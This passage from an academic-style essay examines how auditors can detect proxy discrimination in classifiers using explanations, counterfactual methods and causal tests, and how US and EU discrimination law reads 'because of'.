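| Broken | 18 of 20 | 36 of 60 | 54 of 80 (67.5%) |

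A program trained on the last column, without access to gender, will learn that people with unbroken records repay more often. But within each gender the record makes no difference, so it predicts repayment only because it helps to identify the men. If people with unbroken records did repay more often within each gender, the bank would have a reason for its rule unrelated to gender. The rule and every explanation of its decisions would be the same in both cases, so no test of the finished classifier can tell the two cases apart.

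The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases like the one in the table, as Weerts and colleagues explain. Another of their examples is a car insurer that cannot measure how carefully people drive. Women tend to drive more safely, so its model might favour part-time workers, many of whom are women. But suppose that education weakens religious belief and also widens vocabulary. A hiring program that favours a wide vocabulary will then reject religious people more often. Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination, because the program favours a wide vocabulary as a sign of education.

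According to Sharma, the US Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy also requires that the feature predict the outcome only through its link with the group. Whether a feature counts as a proxy then depends on what the model predicts. Sharma objects to this, but it seems to be an advantage. Goethals and colleagues repeat an example in which height is a reasonable criterion for choosing firefighters but would only stand in for gender in choosing a chief executive.

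An auditor who can retrain the model with gender as an input can also test for substitution, which Tschantz describes as a model using a proxy because it cannot use the attribute itself. With the data in the table, the retrained model would not need the employment record, so if it stopped using the record, the record would look like a substitute for gender. If it kept using the record, the record could still be a substitute, because some training methods give weight to every feature that is correlated with the outcome.

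Finally, somebody may choose a feature in order to discriminate, as in redlining. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan warns that a lender's algorithm can exclude race as an input and still reject people who attended a particular high school, if attendance closely tracks race. The lender might have picked the school for that reason, or the feature might have emerged from training on the data. The code could be identical in both cases, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the lender's emails.

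Philosophers disagree about how much the reasons matter. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) draws on structural theories of racism and describes proxy discrimination as discriminatory effects that arise even when an algorithm has no information about sensitive characteristics. This description would cover the A-level algorithm whatever its designers intended. Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" has no single clear definition and refers to several related concerns, each of which deserves attention.

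### Explanations that apply to only one gender

Sonna and Grastien try to bring proxies within reach of the explanation test. They start from constraints. Write K for the constraints, p for the protected attribute, q for another feature, and ⊨ for "guarantees". Then q is a proxy for p if there is some context Φ, a condition that mentions neither p nor q, such that for some values a and b

K and Φ ⊭ p = a, but K and Φ and (q = b) ⊨ p = a

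At least one possible person must also satisfy K, Φ and q = b, so the context reveals the protected attribute only when combined with the proxy. For example, under a constraint taken from the German credit data, no single woman borrows for a car. Among people borrowing for a car, anyone single must then be a man, so marital status is a proxy for gender in that context.

They apply the same idea to explanations. An explanation is a "factor of proxy discrimination" if it leaves out the protected attribute but every possible person it covers has the same value of that attribute. Their revised definition of bias requires that, for at least one person, every explanation of the decision either mentions the protected attribute or is a factor of proxy discrimination.

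Their main example is a male applicant, Yahya, whom a small neural network rates as a good credit risk. His explanation consists of his age, his savings, the duration of his last loan, the purpose of the loan (a car) and his marital status (single). It does not include gender, so he would have received the same rating if he were a woman, and the decision passes the basic test. But under the constraint, only men can be single and borrowing for a car. Sonna and Grastien conclude that the decision is biased and that Yahya got his good rating primarily because of his gender.

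This conclusion goes beyond their evidence. The definition requires all of Yahya's explanations to be biased, and they show only one. Another order of dropping facts might have led to an explanation without his marital status, which would cover women too. Four more runs of the model would settle the matter:

1. Keep all of Yahya's facts except gender and marital status, and run the model on a man and a woman who are not single. If both get a good rating, he has an explanation that leaves out gender and marital status, and so covers women as well as men.
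2. Restore his marital status, change the purpose of the loan, and run the model on a man and a woman again. If both get a good rating, he has an explanation that leaves out gender and purpose, and it also covers women.
3. If neither attempt succeeds, every explanation of his rating either mentions gender or contains both "single" and "car". The decision is then biased under the definition.

The constraint is also doubtful, because one of Sonna and Grastien's applicants, Hawa, is a single woman borrowing for a car. Her features match Yahya's except for gender and account balance, so she has all five facts in his explanation, and the model rates her as a good risk too. If Hawa can exist, Yahya's explanation does not apply only to men, and the charge of proxy discrimination fails. Otherwise, the explanation they compute for her describes an impossible person. One new applicant can refute a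 constraint learned from data, along with every verdict that relies on it.

Even with reliable constraints, the definition requires certainty, so it misses any proxy with even one exception. If one white family lives in a redlined neighbourhood, {neighbourhood} no longer covers only people of one race, and the lender's refusals are not biased under the definition. The bank's decisions are not biased under it either, because 40 women have unbroken records. An auditor could instead report the make-up of the people each explanation covers. For the bank, {unbroken employment} covers 80 men and 40 women, and {broken employment} covers 20 men and 60 women. Unlike the original test, this requires population data, but it would make redlining visible.

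### Why fairness might require the attribute

Sonna and Grastien also argue that a fair decision may have to use the protected attribute or a proxy for it. They assume that people have aptitudes, such as reliability as a borrower, that do not depend on gender but may show up differently in men's and women's records. Suppose a bank treats an unbroken employment record as a sign of reliability. A woman whose only break was for maternity leave may be just as reliable as a man with no breaks. To treat them alike, the bank has to consider her gender or her maternity leave, and its explanations will then contain a protected attribute or a proxy.

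They formalise this with a mapping that pairs each explanation for one group with a counterpart for the other. A decision is fair if at least one of its explanations has a counterpart that leads to the same decision. Yahya's counterpart is a woman with the same age, savings and loan duration who is not single. The model also rates her as a good risk, so the decision about him is fair by this definition, although they had just found it biased.

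The result depends entirely on the mapping. The credit data doesn't show that a single man borrowing for a car corresponds to a woman who is not single. He could equally well correspond to a single woman borrowing for something else, whom the model might rate differently. The general argument is stronger than the example, because it needs only one case in which the same fact means different things for men and women. The court that subtracts two points from women's risk scores relies on such a difference. In *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They argue that removing sensitive variables can make a model less fair between subgroups, and recommend starting with all the variables that might be relevant.

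### Comparing what would have changed the decision

Other researchers look for proxies in data about many people instead of in constraints. Goethals and colleagues remove the protected attribute, train a model, and then take everyone who gets an unfavourable prediction. For each person and each remaining feature, their method, PreCoF, checks whether changing that feature alone would reverse the prediction. A feature's score is

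(share of the protected group's refusals that it would reverse) − (share of other people's refusals that it would reverse)

A feature scores high if it blocks, say, women more often than men. In the explanation test, such a feature is necessary, meaning that it appears in every minimal sufficient explanation of the refusal. The study used its own exhaustive search instead of a standard explanation program, because a company could adjust the settings of such a program until it hid the bias. A later paper, *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models* by Goethals, Martens and Calders, proposes that independent auditors carry out these tests.

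They trained random forests on five datasets and measured the gap in favourable predictions three times: with the protected attribute, without it, and without both the attribute and the highest-scoring feature.

| Prediction | Protected attribute | Feature with the highest score | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it | Gap without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | Sex | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
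| Reoffending by young people in Catalonia | Foreign status | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Violent crime in US communities | Race | Children of parents who never married | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| School grades | Gender | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | Law school admission test score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

The gaps are in percentage points. The figure of 11.9 for Catalonia may be a mistake, because the two rates it is based on differ by only 6.0, but the gap shrinks with either figure.

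In Catalonia, the method found that national group was an obvious proxy for foreign status. With foreign status already removed, removing national group as well nearly closed the gap. In the Adult data, removing marital status hardly helped, probably because the model still received relationship status, and only men had the value "husband". Removing both the protected attribute and its proxy reduced accuracy by 3.6 points on the school grades and by no more than 1.2 points on any other dataset.

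The school grades example supports the claim that a fair model may need the protected attribute. Girls had higher average grades than boys, but more of them attended the school with the lower average. With gender as an input, the model slightly favoured girls over otherwise identical boys. Three boys would have had a better prediction as girls, and no girl would have had a better one as a boy. Without gender, the predictions for girls depended more on their school, and the gap against them rose from 4.3 to 11.5 points. The explanation test would have flagged gender-dependent decisions only in the first model, even though the second treated girls worse.

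PreCoF can give a score of zero to a proxy that causes the whole gap in approvals. The bank that requires unbroken employment, for example, refuses 60 women and 20 men. Changing the employment record would reverse every refusal, so the score is 100% − 100% = 0. This happens because the method counts only people who were refused. If it divided by all applicants instead, changing the record would reverse refusals for 60% of women and 20% of men, and the difference of 40 points would equal the gap in approvals. The method also misses overlapping proxies. If either a career break or part-time work is enough for a refusal, changing only one of them does not reverse the refusal of a woman with both. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that they change only one feature at a time and suggest extending the method.

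Removing a proxy seems to help most when past decisions were unfair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that strong proxies increase the risk of discrimination, particularly when the outcomes in the training data are biased, and that removing correlated features in that case can reduce the risk.

Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, use a second classifier that predicts gender or race from the remaining features. For each refused applicant, a program generates 100 altered versions that the first classifier would accept, and the second classifier predicts the group of each. If the changes that get a woman's loan approved also lead the second classifier to predict that she is a man, the first classifier may be rewarding male characteristics.

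On the Adult data, the second classifier identified gender with about 85% accuracy. The researchers then removed age, race, marital status and every feature closely correlated with them or with gender. Only six features remained, and accuracy fell to about 75%. That is a modest result, since guessing "man" every time would have been right for 68% of people. Even so, the altered versions changed group much more often for the disadvantaged group than for the other. These are the differences for one popular type of model, XGBoost, in percentage points:

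| Data | Attribute | Altered versions invented by the program | Altered versions taken from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gender | 70 | 78 |
| Adult, six features | Gender | 69 | 59 |
| Crime | Race | 79 | 77 |
| German credit | Gender | 8 | 32 |

The German figures are the least reliable, because the test covered only 100 people and the second classifier was not very accurate. The method of generating alternatives also affects the results. With logistic regression, a simpler model, the difference on the six Adult features was 40 points using invented people and 8 using real ones.

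This test can detect the proxy that PreCoF misses. Most people with broken employment records are women and most with unbroken records are men, so the change that gets a refused woman a loan also changes her predicted gender. Cornacchia and colleagues go too far in saying that such a change demonstrates bias, because the same thing would happen if unbroken employment predicted repayment equally well for men and women. The test shows that the model relies on features that reveal gender, but not whether it relies on them because they reveal gender.

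### Protecting everything that gender influences

A more radical answer is to protect the proxies as well. Under counterfactual fairness, a definition from 2017, a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. If the protected attribute is gender, the comparison changes the person's gender and everything it influenced, such as their career. A classifier can satisfy this definition by using only features that gender does not influence.

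Cooper and Bousdira give a version without probabilities, which they call fairness through causal independence. The auditor draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and marks as protected every feature reachable by following arrows from a protected attribute. The classifier passes if it can be written as a function of the other features. The auditor can then apply the explanation test as before, with this longer list of protected features.

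Excluding every feature that the protected attribute influences may leave little to base a decision on. If gender influences employment records, the bank can no longer use them, and since it has no other information, it must treat all applicants alike. Cooper and Bousdira therefore mention "resolving variables", features that a protected attribute influences in a way that practitioners accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley admissions case, for example, a university might accept an applicant's choice of department as a resolving variable even if gender influenced that choice. Cooper and Bousdira leave these decisions to experts in each field. Much of the disagreement about whether a rule is fair is then about which exceptions to allow.

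The auditor also has to know the causal relations in the data. Goethals and colleagues object that these are unknown in practice and that counterfactual fairness depends on untestable assumptions. Two auditors with different causal graphs can reach opposite verdicts on the same classifier. Even a correct graph can permit the use of a proxy. In the vocabulary example, education influences both religion and vocabulary, but no arrow leads from religion to vocabulary, so the hiring program may continue to use vocabulary.

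FlipTest, a method that Goethals and colleagues describe, works without the causal graph. It pairs each woman with a man so that the total difference within the pairs is as small as possible. At the bank, this would pair the 40 women with unbroken records with men who also have them, and 20 of the other women with the 20 men with broken records. The remaining 40 women, who have broken records, would be paired with men who have unbroken ones. The bank refuses these women and approves their counterparts, so the auditor would examine their cases. However, the pairs do not show that any of these women would have had an unbroken record as a man.

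### Whether people notice a proxy

A company might give its staff explanations in the hope that they will recognise a proxy and overrule the model. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350 people, who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loans came from the website Prosper, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender and university. They trained one model to be biased against women and another against people from women's colleges. Participants saw either the applicant's gender or the university, never both.

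Each participant first judged ten applicants with the help of a model that predicted on-time repayment for three of five men and two of five women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The chart made people more likely to notice that the model was unfair when it included gender, but had no significant effect when it included university instead.

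In both cases, however, the charts made people's own decisions less fair. Participants who saw them accepted fewer women, even when they had recognised the bias. Some adopted the model's bias about the colleges. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college".

The researchers then told participants that the model had accepted women at a much lower rate than men, and told some of them which universities were linked to which gender. Among those who saw universities but no charts, people who received both facts were more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. Among those who saw universities and charts, the same information led them to accept more women and lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point. The information mostly undid the harm from the charts. People who received both charts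 and information were better at recognising the bias than people who received neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer.

The participants were not loan officers, and the charts scored each feature's influence instead of listing facts that guaranteed the decision. Readers might find a women's college harder to overlook if {women's college} were the whole explanation for a refusal than if it were one bar among several. But they would still have to know which colleges are for women and what to do about such an explanation. One participant, who thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college, worried about discrimination but could not tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

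## What it means to decide because of an attribute

The unemployed woman asked whether the bank refused her because she is a woman. She and the bank agree about every decision the rule would make but disagree about what "because" means, so running the program again will not settle the question.

Darwiche and Hirth define a decision as made because of certain facts only if those facts are its sole minimal sufficient explanation. Under this definition, the bank refused the employed woman because she is a woman, and the unemployed man because he is unemployed. The unemployed woman has two explanations, so no such statement is true of her. Scott has four explanations, each combining his rich hometown with different facts, so the college did not admit him because of his hometown, even though it would have rejected him without it. Few people would use "because" so narrowly. Two looser meanings,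 both from accident law, are closer to what the explanation test finds.

### But-for causes and necessary elements

A but-for cause is a factor without which the decision would have been different. If gender is the only protected attribute and appears in every explanation of a decision, it is a but-for cause of that decision. Several protected attributes may be a but-for cause together even if none of them is one alone. For example, Bob's gender and hometown are a but-for cause of his admission only in combination.

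This definition fails in a case lawyers have long known. Two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither is a but-for cause. *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* (Bavli, 2021) quotes a legal treatise according to which this result is "almost always condemned".

The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which Wright (1985) set out in *Causation in Tort Law*, avoids the problem. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. The first fire was a cause because it was enough to destroy the lodge when combined with dry timber and the absence of rain, which were not enough on their own. The second fire was a cause for the same reason.

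Huang and colleagues' condition for a relevant attribute has the same form as the NESS test. If we treat the applicant's recorded facts as the existing conditions and the classifier as the law that connects them to the outcome, any attribute in at least one minimal sufficient explanation passes the test. The unemployed woman's two explanations, {unemployed} and {woman}, correspond to the two fires.

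The NESS test also counts much smaller contributions. In a 1904 New York case, 26 mill owners each put a little sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a neighbour's land useless. No owner's share was enough to do this alone, and the creek would probably still have stunk if any one owner had put in nothing. But each share was a necessary part of some combination just large enough to do the damage. Likewise, if a student succeeds in 20 tests and needs only ten to pass, every success is part of at least one explanation of the pass.

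Katz (2006), in *The Fundamental Incoherence of Title VII*, sorts causal standards for discrimination cases by whether a factor has to be necessary for the decision, sufficient for it, both, or neither. Each possibility has a counterpart among the explanations:

| The attribute was | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | It is the only explanation | Gender, for the employed woman |
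| Necessary only | It is in all of them, with other facts | Gender, for the employed man |
| Sufficient only | It is one of several explanations by itself | Gender, for the unemployed woman |
| Neither, but it had some force | It is in some of them, with other facts | Rich hometown, for Lisa |
| Not a cause | It is in none of them | Gender, for the unemployed man |

Here, an attribute is sufficient if it guarantees the decision whatever else is true. In *A Rosetta Stone for Causation* (2018), Katz calls this strong sufficiency and finds it hard to imagine a real example, since nobody can injure a person who does not exist. In a classifier it is ordinary, because the table covers only the recorded features. Katz prefers a weaker notion from the legal scholar Andrew Verstein, who calls a factor independently sufficient if it would bring about the decision without one rival factor, with everything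 else in place. Lisa's hometown is independently sufficient because, with her good grades, it would have got her in without the exam. Under this definition, her case belongs in the third row.

### Where the match is imperfect

Suppose the second fire reaches the lodge just after the first has burned it down. Under the NESS test, only the first is a cause, because there is nothing left for the second to burn. Minimal sufficient explanations cannot make this distinction, since they depend only on the decision the classifier gives each input.

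The bank's decision tree, for example, checks employment first and immediately refuses anyone unemployed. It never checks the unemployed woman's gender, yet {woman} is still one of her explanations. A tree that checked gender first would refuse her without checking her employment status. The two trees make the same decisions and have the same explanations. But if a cause has to take part in the process that produces the outcome, her gender did not cause the first refusal and her unemployment did not cause the second. An auditor who cares about this difference has to read the code, but a neural network may have no such order to find, because it usually processes all its inputs together.

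A program can also penalize someone for their sex even when no explanation for the decision includes sex. Suppose an employer's program gives 10 penalty points to applicants who are out of work and 4 to women, and rejects anyone with 10 or more. A woman who is out of work gets 14 points, 4 of them for her sex. But the program rejects exactly the applicants who are out of work, so {out of work} is the only explanation for her rejection, and no decision depends on sex.

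The word "sufficient" is also ambiguous. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, distinguish lawful from causal sufficiency. A falling barometer may reliably precede a storm without causing it. If "sufficient" in the NESS test means only "reliably followed by", the test will count the barometer as a cause, and if it means "causally sufficient", the test relies on the idea of causation it was supposed to explain. The problem is small for a classifier whose inputs the auditor can set freely, because the inputs determine the output and not the reverse. It returns when constraints rule out some combinations of inputs. If men cannot be pregnant, for example, being a man guarantees that a patient gets no vitamins from the clinic, even though the clinic's rule depends only on pregnancy.

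Even a perfect match would cover only the step from the record to the decision. If the woman lost her job because of her sex, her sex helped cause the refusal, even at a bank that considers only employment.

### The dispute, premise by premise

The bank's argument about the unemployed woman has two premises:

1. A decision is made because of an attribute only if it would have been different without that attribute.
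2. The bank would have refused her if she had been a man.

It follows that the bank did not refuse her because she is a woman. Her argument also has two:

1. A decision is made because of an attribute if that attribute was enough to bring it about.
2. Being a woman was enough for the refusal.

It follows that the bank did refuse her because she is a woman. An auditor can verify the second premise of each argument, so only the first premises are in dispute.

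The bank's first premise also rules out the reason the bank gave. If she had had a job, the bank would still have refused her for being a woman, so by that premise it did not refuse her because she was unemployed. Her only contrastive explanation, {unemployed, woman}, shows that the two facts made the difference together, but if the bank relies on this, it makes her gender part of the cause again.

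The bank could instead treat the two grounds differently because only one is objectionable. Accident law has a precedent for this. Bavli notes that in a 1927 Wisconsin case about two merging fires, the court was willing to hold a wrongdoer liable even though the other fire would have done the same damage, but it accepted an exception if the other fire had a natural origin. The owner would then have lost the property without anyone's wrongdoing. Similarly, a bank with a neutral rule against lending to the unemployed would have refused this woman, so compensating her for the lost loan would leave her better off than fair treatment would have. This is a good argument about compensation but a weaker argument that the bank did not discriminate, because she still faced a rule that no woman could satisfy.

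Her first premise may count too many attributes as reasons for a decision, especially if it also covers attributes that were sufficient only in combination with other facts. It would then imply that the college admitted Robin because Robin came from a rich town, even though Robin would have been admitted from any town. She can reply that people often give two reasons for one decision, each sufficient on its own, without seeming to contradict themselves.

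In one of Bavli's examples, an employer who wants to promote a man passes over a woman who also happens to be far less qualified. Under the but-for test the employer escapes liability by luck, and employers who know this can usually find some lawful ground to point to. Bavli would instead hold the employer liable under the NESS test and rely on the rules about damages to prevent windfalls. Bavli's *Causation in Civil Rights Legislation* (2021) proposes amending the statutes to include a standard of this kind. Katz separates liability from damages further, proposing that the law penalise discriminatory conduct whatever its effect on the victim, and compensate the victim, in proportion to fault, if the attribute was either necessary or sufficient.

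### How US courts have read "because of"

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating against someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Suppose an employer uses the bank's rule to hire, rejecting anyone who is unemployed or a woman. The legal outcome for an unemployed woman has changed over time and still depends on the statute.

In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a woman sued an accounting firm that had passed her over for partnership. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed, though not in a single opinion, on a two-stage procedure. The employee first had to show that her sex was a motivating or substantial factor in the decision. The employer could then avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Our applicant would pass the first stage because one of her explanations includes sex,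 but she would lose at the second because the other does not.

Since Congress changed the law in 1991, an employee can establish a violation by showing that the attribute was a motivating factor, even if other factors also motivated the decision. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages and does not have to hire or promote the employee, but a court can still declare the practice unlawful, forbid it and award some legal fees.

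The Court did not extend this rule to other statutes, or to Title VII's provision on retaliation. It required but-for causation in claims of age discrimination in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), retaliation against employees who complain of discrimination in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), and race discrimination in contracts under section 1981, which dates from 1866, in *Comcast* (2020).

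| Rule | Covers | Explanations that must contain the attribute | If a lawful ground was also enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Price Waterhouse* | Title VII until 1991 | Some at the first stage, all if the employer contests it | No liability |
| 1991 amendment | Title VII, except retaliation | Some for a violation, all for damages or the job | A declaration, an injunction and some fees |
| *Gross* and *Nassar* | Age, retaliation | All | No liability |
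| *Comcast* | Race in contracts | All | No liability |

The same rejection can therefore have two legal results. According to *Cross Statute Employment Discrimination Claims and the Need for a Super Statute* (2022), employees can bring the type of race claim at issue in *Comcast* under section 1981, Title VII or both. If an employer rejected anyone who was black or unemployed, an unemployed black applicant would have a claim under Title VII but not under section 1981.

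"Some" only approximates the motivating-factor rule. Bavli criticises that rule as vague because it lets a jury rely on intuition about whether a factor played a role. A jury might well find that sex motivated the program with penalty points, even though sex is in no explanation. It might also find that sex did not motivate a decision tree that rejected the applicant before reading her sex, even though {woman} is one of her explanations.

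It is easier to prove what a classifier would have decided than what a person would have decided. In *Price Waterhouse* the employer had to prove what it would have decided about a man, while in *Gross* the employee had to prove what the employer would have decided about someone younger. The burden of proof can settle a case about human decisions because nobody can repeat a partners' meeting with one fact changed. With a classifier, one or a few extra runs give the answer, so access to the program matters more than who has the burden of proof.

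In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. It compared a man and a woman who are both attracted to men. If the employer fires only the man, sex is a but-for cause, even though it is not the only one. In the test's terms, the explanation {man, attracted to men} contains a protected attribute. Under Title VII, a but-for cause is enough for liability but not required.

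The employers preferred to compare a gay man with a gay woman, both of whom they would fire. The way a program records employees can support either side. If its features are sex and "attracted to men", its decisions to fire gay employees depend on sex. If its features are sex and "attracted to the same sex", the only explanation of each firing is {attracted to the same sex}, and no decision depends on sex, even though the program fires the same people. Ignatiev and colleagues require a test for bias in data to give the same result however features are coded, but only when the recoding keeps protected and unprotected features separate. Switching between these two codings mixes them, so an auditor has to decide what it means to change a person's sex and nothing else.

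### Can anyone change only sex?

Some scholars think no choice of features can give this comparison a sound meaning. Its usual legal formulation, which Phenomenal World (2019) quotes from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this model of discrimination in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*.

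Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the objection in detail. The comparison assumes that sex is a separate trait that causes other things, such as which subject a person studies. They argue that many of those supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If so, it makes no sense to change a person's sex and keep the rest the same, just as you can't remove a hydrogen atom from a water molecule and still have water.

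Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as their main analogy. A particular Catholic may stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic. But if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, being Catholic would no longer mean the same thing. A researcher who holds churchgoing and belief constant to isolate the effect of "being Catholic" therefore removes part of what the word refers to. They make the same point about the Berkeley admissions data. Fewer women apply to study mathematics partly because people regard it as a male subject, and associations like this are part of what gives sex its social meaning.

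The objection applies most directly to counterfactual fairness, because that definition requires imagining the person in a different group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) extends the objection to explanations of automated decisions and warns that such explanations may need an incoherent theory of what race is.

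A defender of the explanation test can answer that it changes inputs, not people. The auditor changes the gender field in the bank's program from "woman" to "man" and checks whether the decision changes. The result is a fact about a function, and establishing it doesn't require anyone to imagine the applicant as a man. Researchers who study human decisions similarly answer that they change what the decision-maker believes about a person's race, not the race itself. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists this among the main responses to the problem.

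In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) reply that believing someone to be black changes how people see everything else about that person. In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to regard a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was black. In such cases there is no separate perception of race that a researcher could change while the perception of the behaviour stays the same.

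This is less of a problem for the explanation test. A decision tree receives a three-year career break as the number three, no matter who took it. A language model might interpret the break differently depending on whether the name on the résumé is a man's or a woman's. If so, its decision depends on the name, and the auditor will find this by changing the name. The test doesn't need to separate the name's direct effect from its effect on how the model interprets the rest of the résumé.

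The defence still requires replacing the claim "the bank would have refused her if she had been a man" with the much narrower claim "the bank would have refused an application with the same entries and 'man' in the gender field". As a man, she might have had a different career and a different application, and the test cannot show how the bank would have decided on that application.

The explanation test also leaves the auditor to justify which features stay fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticise researchers who compare black and white defendants with the same criminal record and income and present the result as a neutral measurement. By holding those features constant, the researchers take a view on which differences would justify different treatment. The explanation test makes this choice visible, because the auditor has to list the protected features.

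Finally, the auditor has to connect the program's field for sex with sex as a social category. This is easy if decisions depend on the field, because a bank that refuses applications marked "woman" and accepts identical ones marked "man" is treating women worse, whatever else being a woman involves. A negative finding is harder to interpret, because the bank may still respond to other things that make up the category, such as part-time work or time spent raising children.

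### Dependence, intention and wrongness

A positive finding does not show that anyone meant to treat women worse. US law often conflates treating people differently because of an attribute with intending to discriminate. Eyer (2021) traces this to the period when courts first recognised disparate treatment as a legal theory and assumed it was the same as intentional discrimination. Eyer argues in *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* that the recent cases on but-for causes are simply another way of prohibiting disparate treatment in the literal sense, different treatment because of the attribute.

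With human decision-makers the two are hard to separate, since the law looks for the cause of a decision among the decision-maker's motives, but a program has no motives. A manager who dislikes women could have written the bank's rule, or a training program could have produced it by copying past refusals. The rule could also be an accident of training, like the gender-based predictions of who would enjoy a hike. The explanations are the same in every case. Conversely, redlining can be deliberate even though race appears in no explanation.

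Intentions belong to the people who design, buy and use the program, and an audit can change what those people know. A bank may not know that its program refuses employed women whom it would accept if they were men. After an auditor shows the bank two applications that differ only in sex and get different decisions, the bank can no longer use the program unknowingly.

A positive finding also does not show that anything is wrong. Few people would object to a hospital program that recommends a pregnancy test before certain X-rays only for women, even though its decisions depend on sex. The court that corrects women's risk scores uses gender to make its predictions more accurate.

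What a finding implies about wrongdoing depends partly on why discrimination is wrong. If it is wrong because it makes people worse off, the auditor mainly needs to check whether the attribute is in every explanation. The employed woman lost a loan because of the bank's policy towards women, but the unemployed woman did not. The auditor would also have to check who benefits, since a decision that depends on the attribute can grant a loan as well as refuse one.

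If discrimination is wrong because it treats some people as inferior, the unemployed woman has a complaint too. Under the bank's rule, being a woman is enough for a refusal, and she can find that degrading whether or not she has a job. An attribute that appears in only some of the explanations for a decision can then be evidence that the decision wronged the applicant herself, and not just others.

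Hu and Kohler-Hausmann connect the wrong of sex discrimination to what it means in a society to be a woman. In their view, acting on that meaning distinguishes sex discrimination from mere irrationality or meanness about a physical feature. Kohler-Hausmann accordingly calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. Suppose that, through an accident of training, a neural network refuses women whose account numbers end in seven but accepts men whose numbers also end in seven. Those refusals depend on gender, and the women have good reason to complain, but on this view the fault may be closer to a malfunction than to sex discrimination. A rule that refuses anyone who has taken time off to raise children could be discriminatory on the same view, even though none of its explanations include gender.

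Discrimination may also be wrong because the attribute is irrelevant to the purpose of the decision. The auditor then needs evidence about the world as well as the explanations. On this account, the two-point correction to women's risk scores is defensible if women reoffend less often than men with the same score, and the bank's refusal of all women is not defensible if women repay their loans as reliably as men.

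## What a finding is worth under discrimination law

An auditor who finds gender in every explanation of the bank's decision to refuse the employed woman has shown how the bank's program behaves. Winning in court also requires showing that the bank broke a particular law. EU and UK law distinguish direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, which is applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. US law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

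A finding that a protected attribute drives a classifier's decisions is evidence of direct discrimination or disparate treatment, but the absence of such a finding does not rule out indirect discrimination or disparate impact. The bank that requires an unbroken employment record passes the explanation test but approves men at twice the rate of women. A court could still ask it to justify the rule, for example by showing how well the record predicts repayment.

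Weerts and colleagues explain that disparate treatment in US law requires either an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification by the protected attribute. Direct discrimination in EU law does not require intent or, as *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes, any moral wrongdoing, so it is a better match for a test that cannot show motive. In the US, a positive finding helps mainly because a program that decides by gender classifies people explicitly. The Supreme Court held in *Johnson Controls* (1991) that a battery maker's ban on fertile women in jobs involving lead was disparate treatment, even though the company meant to protect their future children.

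Accuracy is usually no defence to direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled against insurance premiums based on gender, although gender helps predict claims. The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Manhart* (1978), where an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. An insurer or employer therefore can't assume that a correction like the two points subtracted from women's risk scores is lawful just because it improves predictions.

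### Less favourable treatment, covered decisions and exceptions

A decision can depend on gender without treating anyone less favourably. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh) describes an algorithm that Austria's employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm lowered the predicted chances of women. The service supported only people whose predicted chances were between 25% and 66%. Suppose that being a woman lowered the prediction by five percentage points. A woman whose predicted chances fell from 27% to 22% would lose support, while one whose predicted chances fell from 68% to 63% would gain it. Both decisions depend on gender, but only the first puts the woman at a disadvantage.

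Fahimi and colleagues see legal claims as a response to data that misrepresent reality because of structural inequality. If a model accurately reflects women's lower chances, they recommend social and political remedies instead. *Test-Achats* suggests that accurate models can also be open to legal challenge, since a true statistical difference did not protect the insurers.

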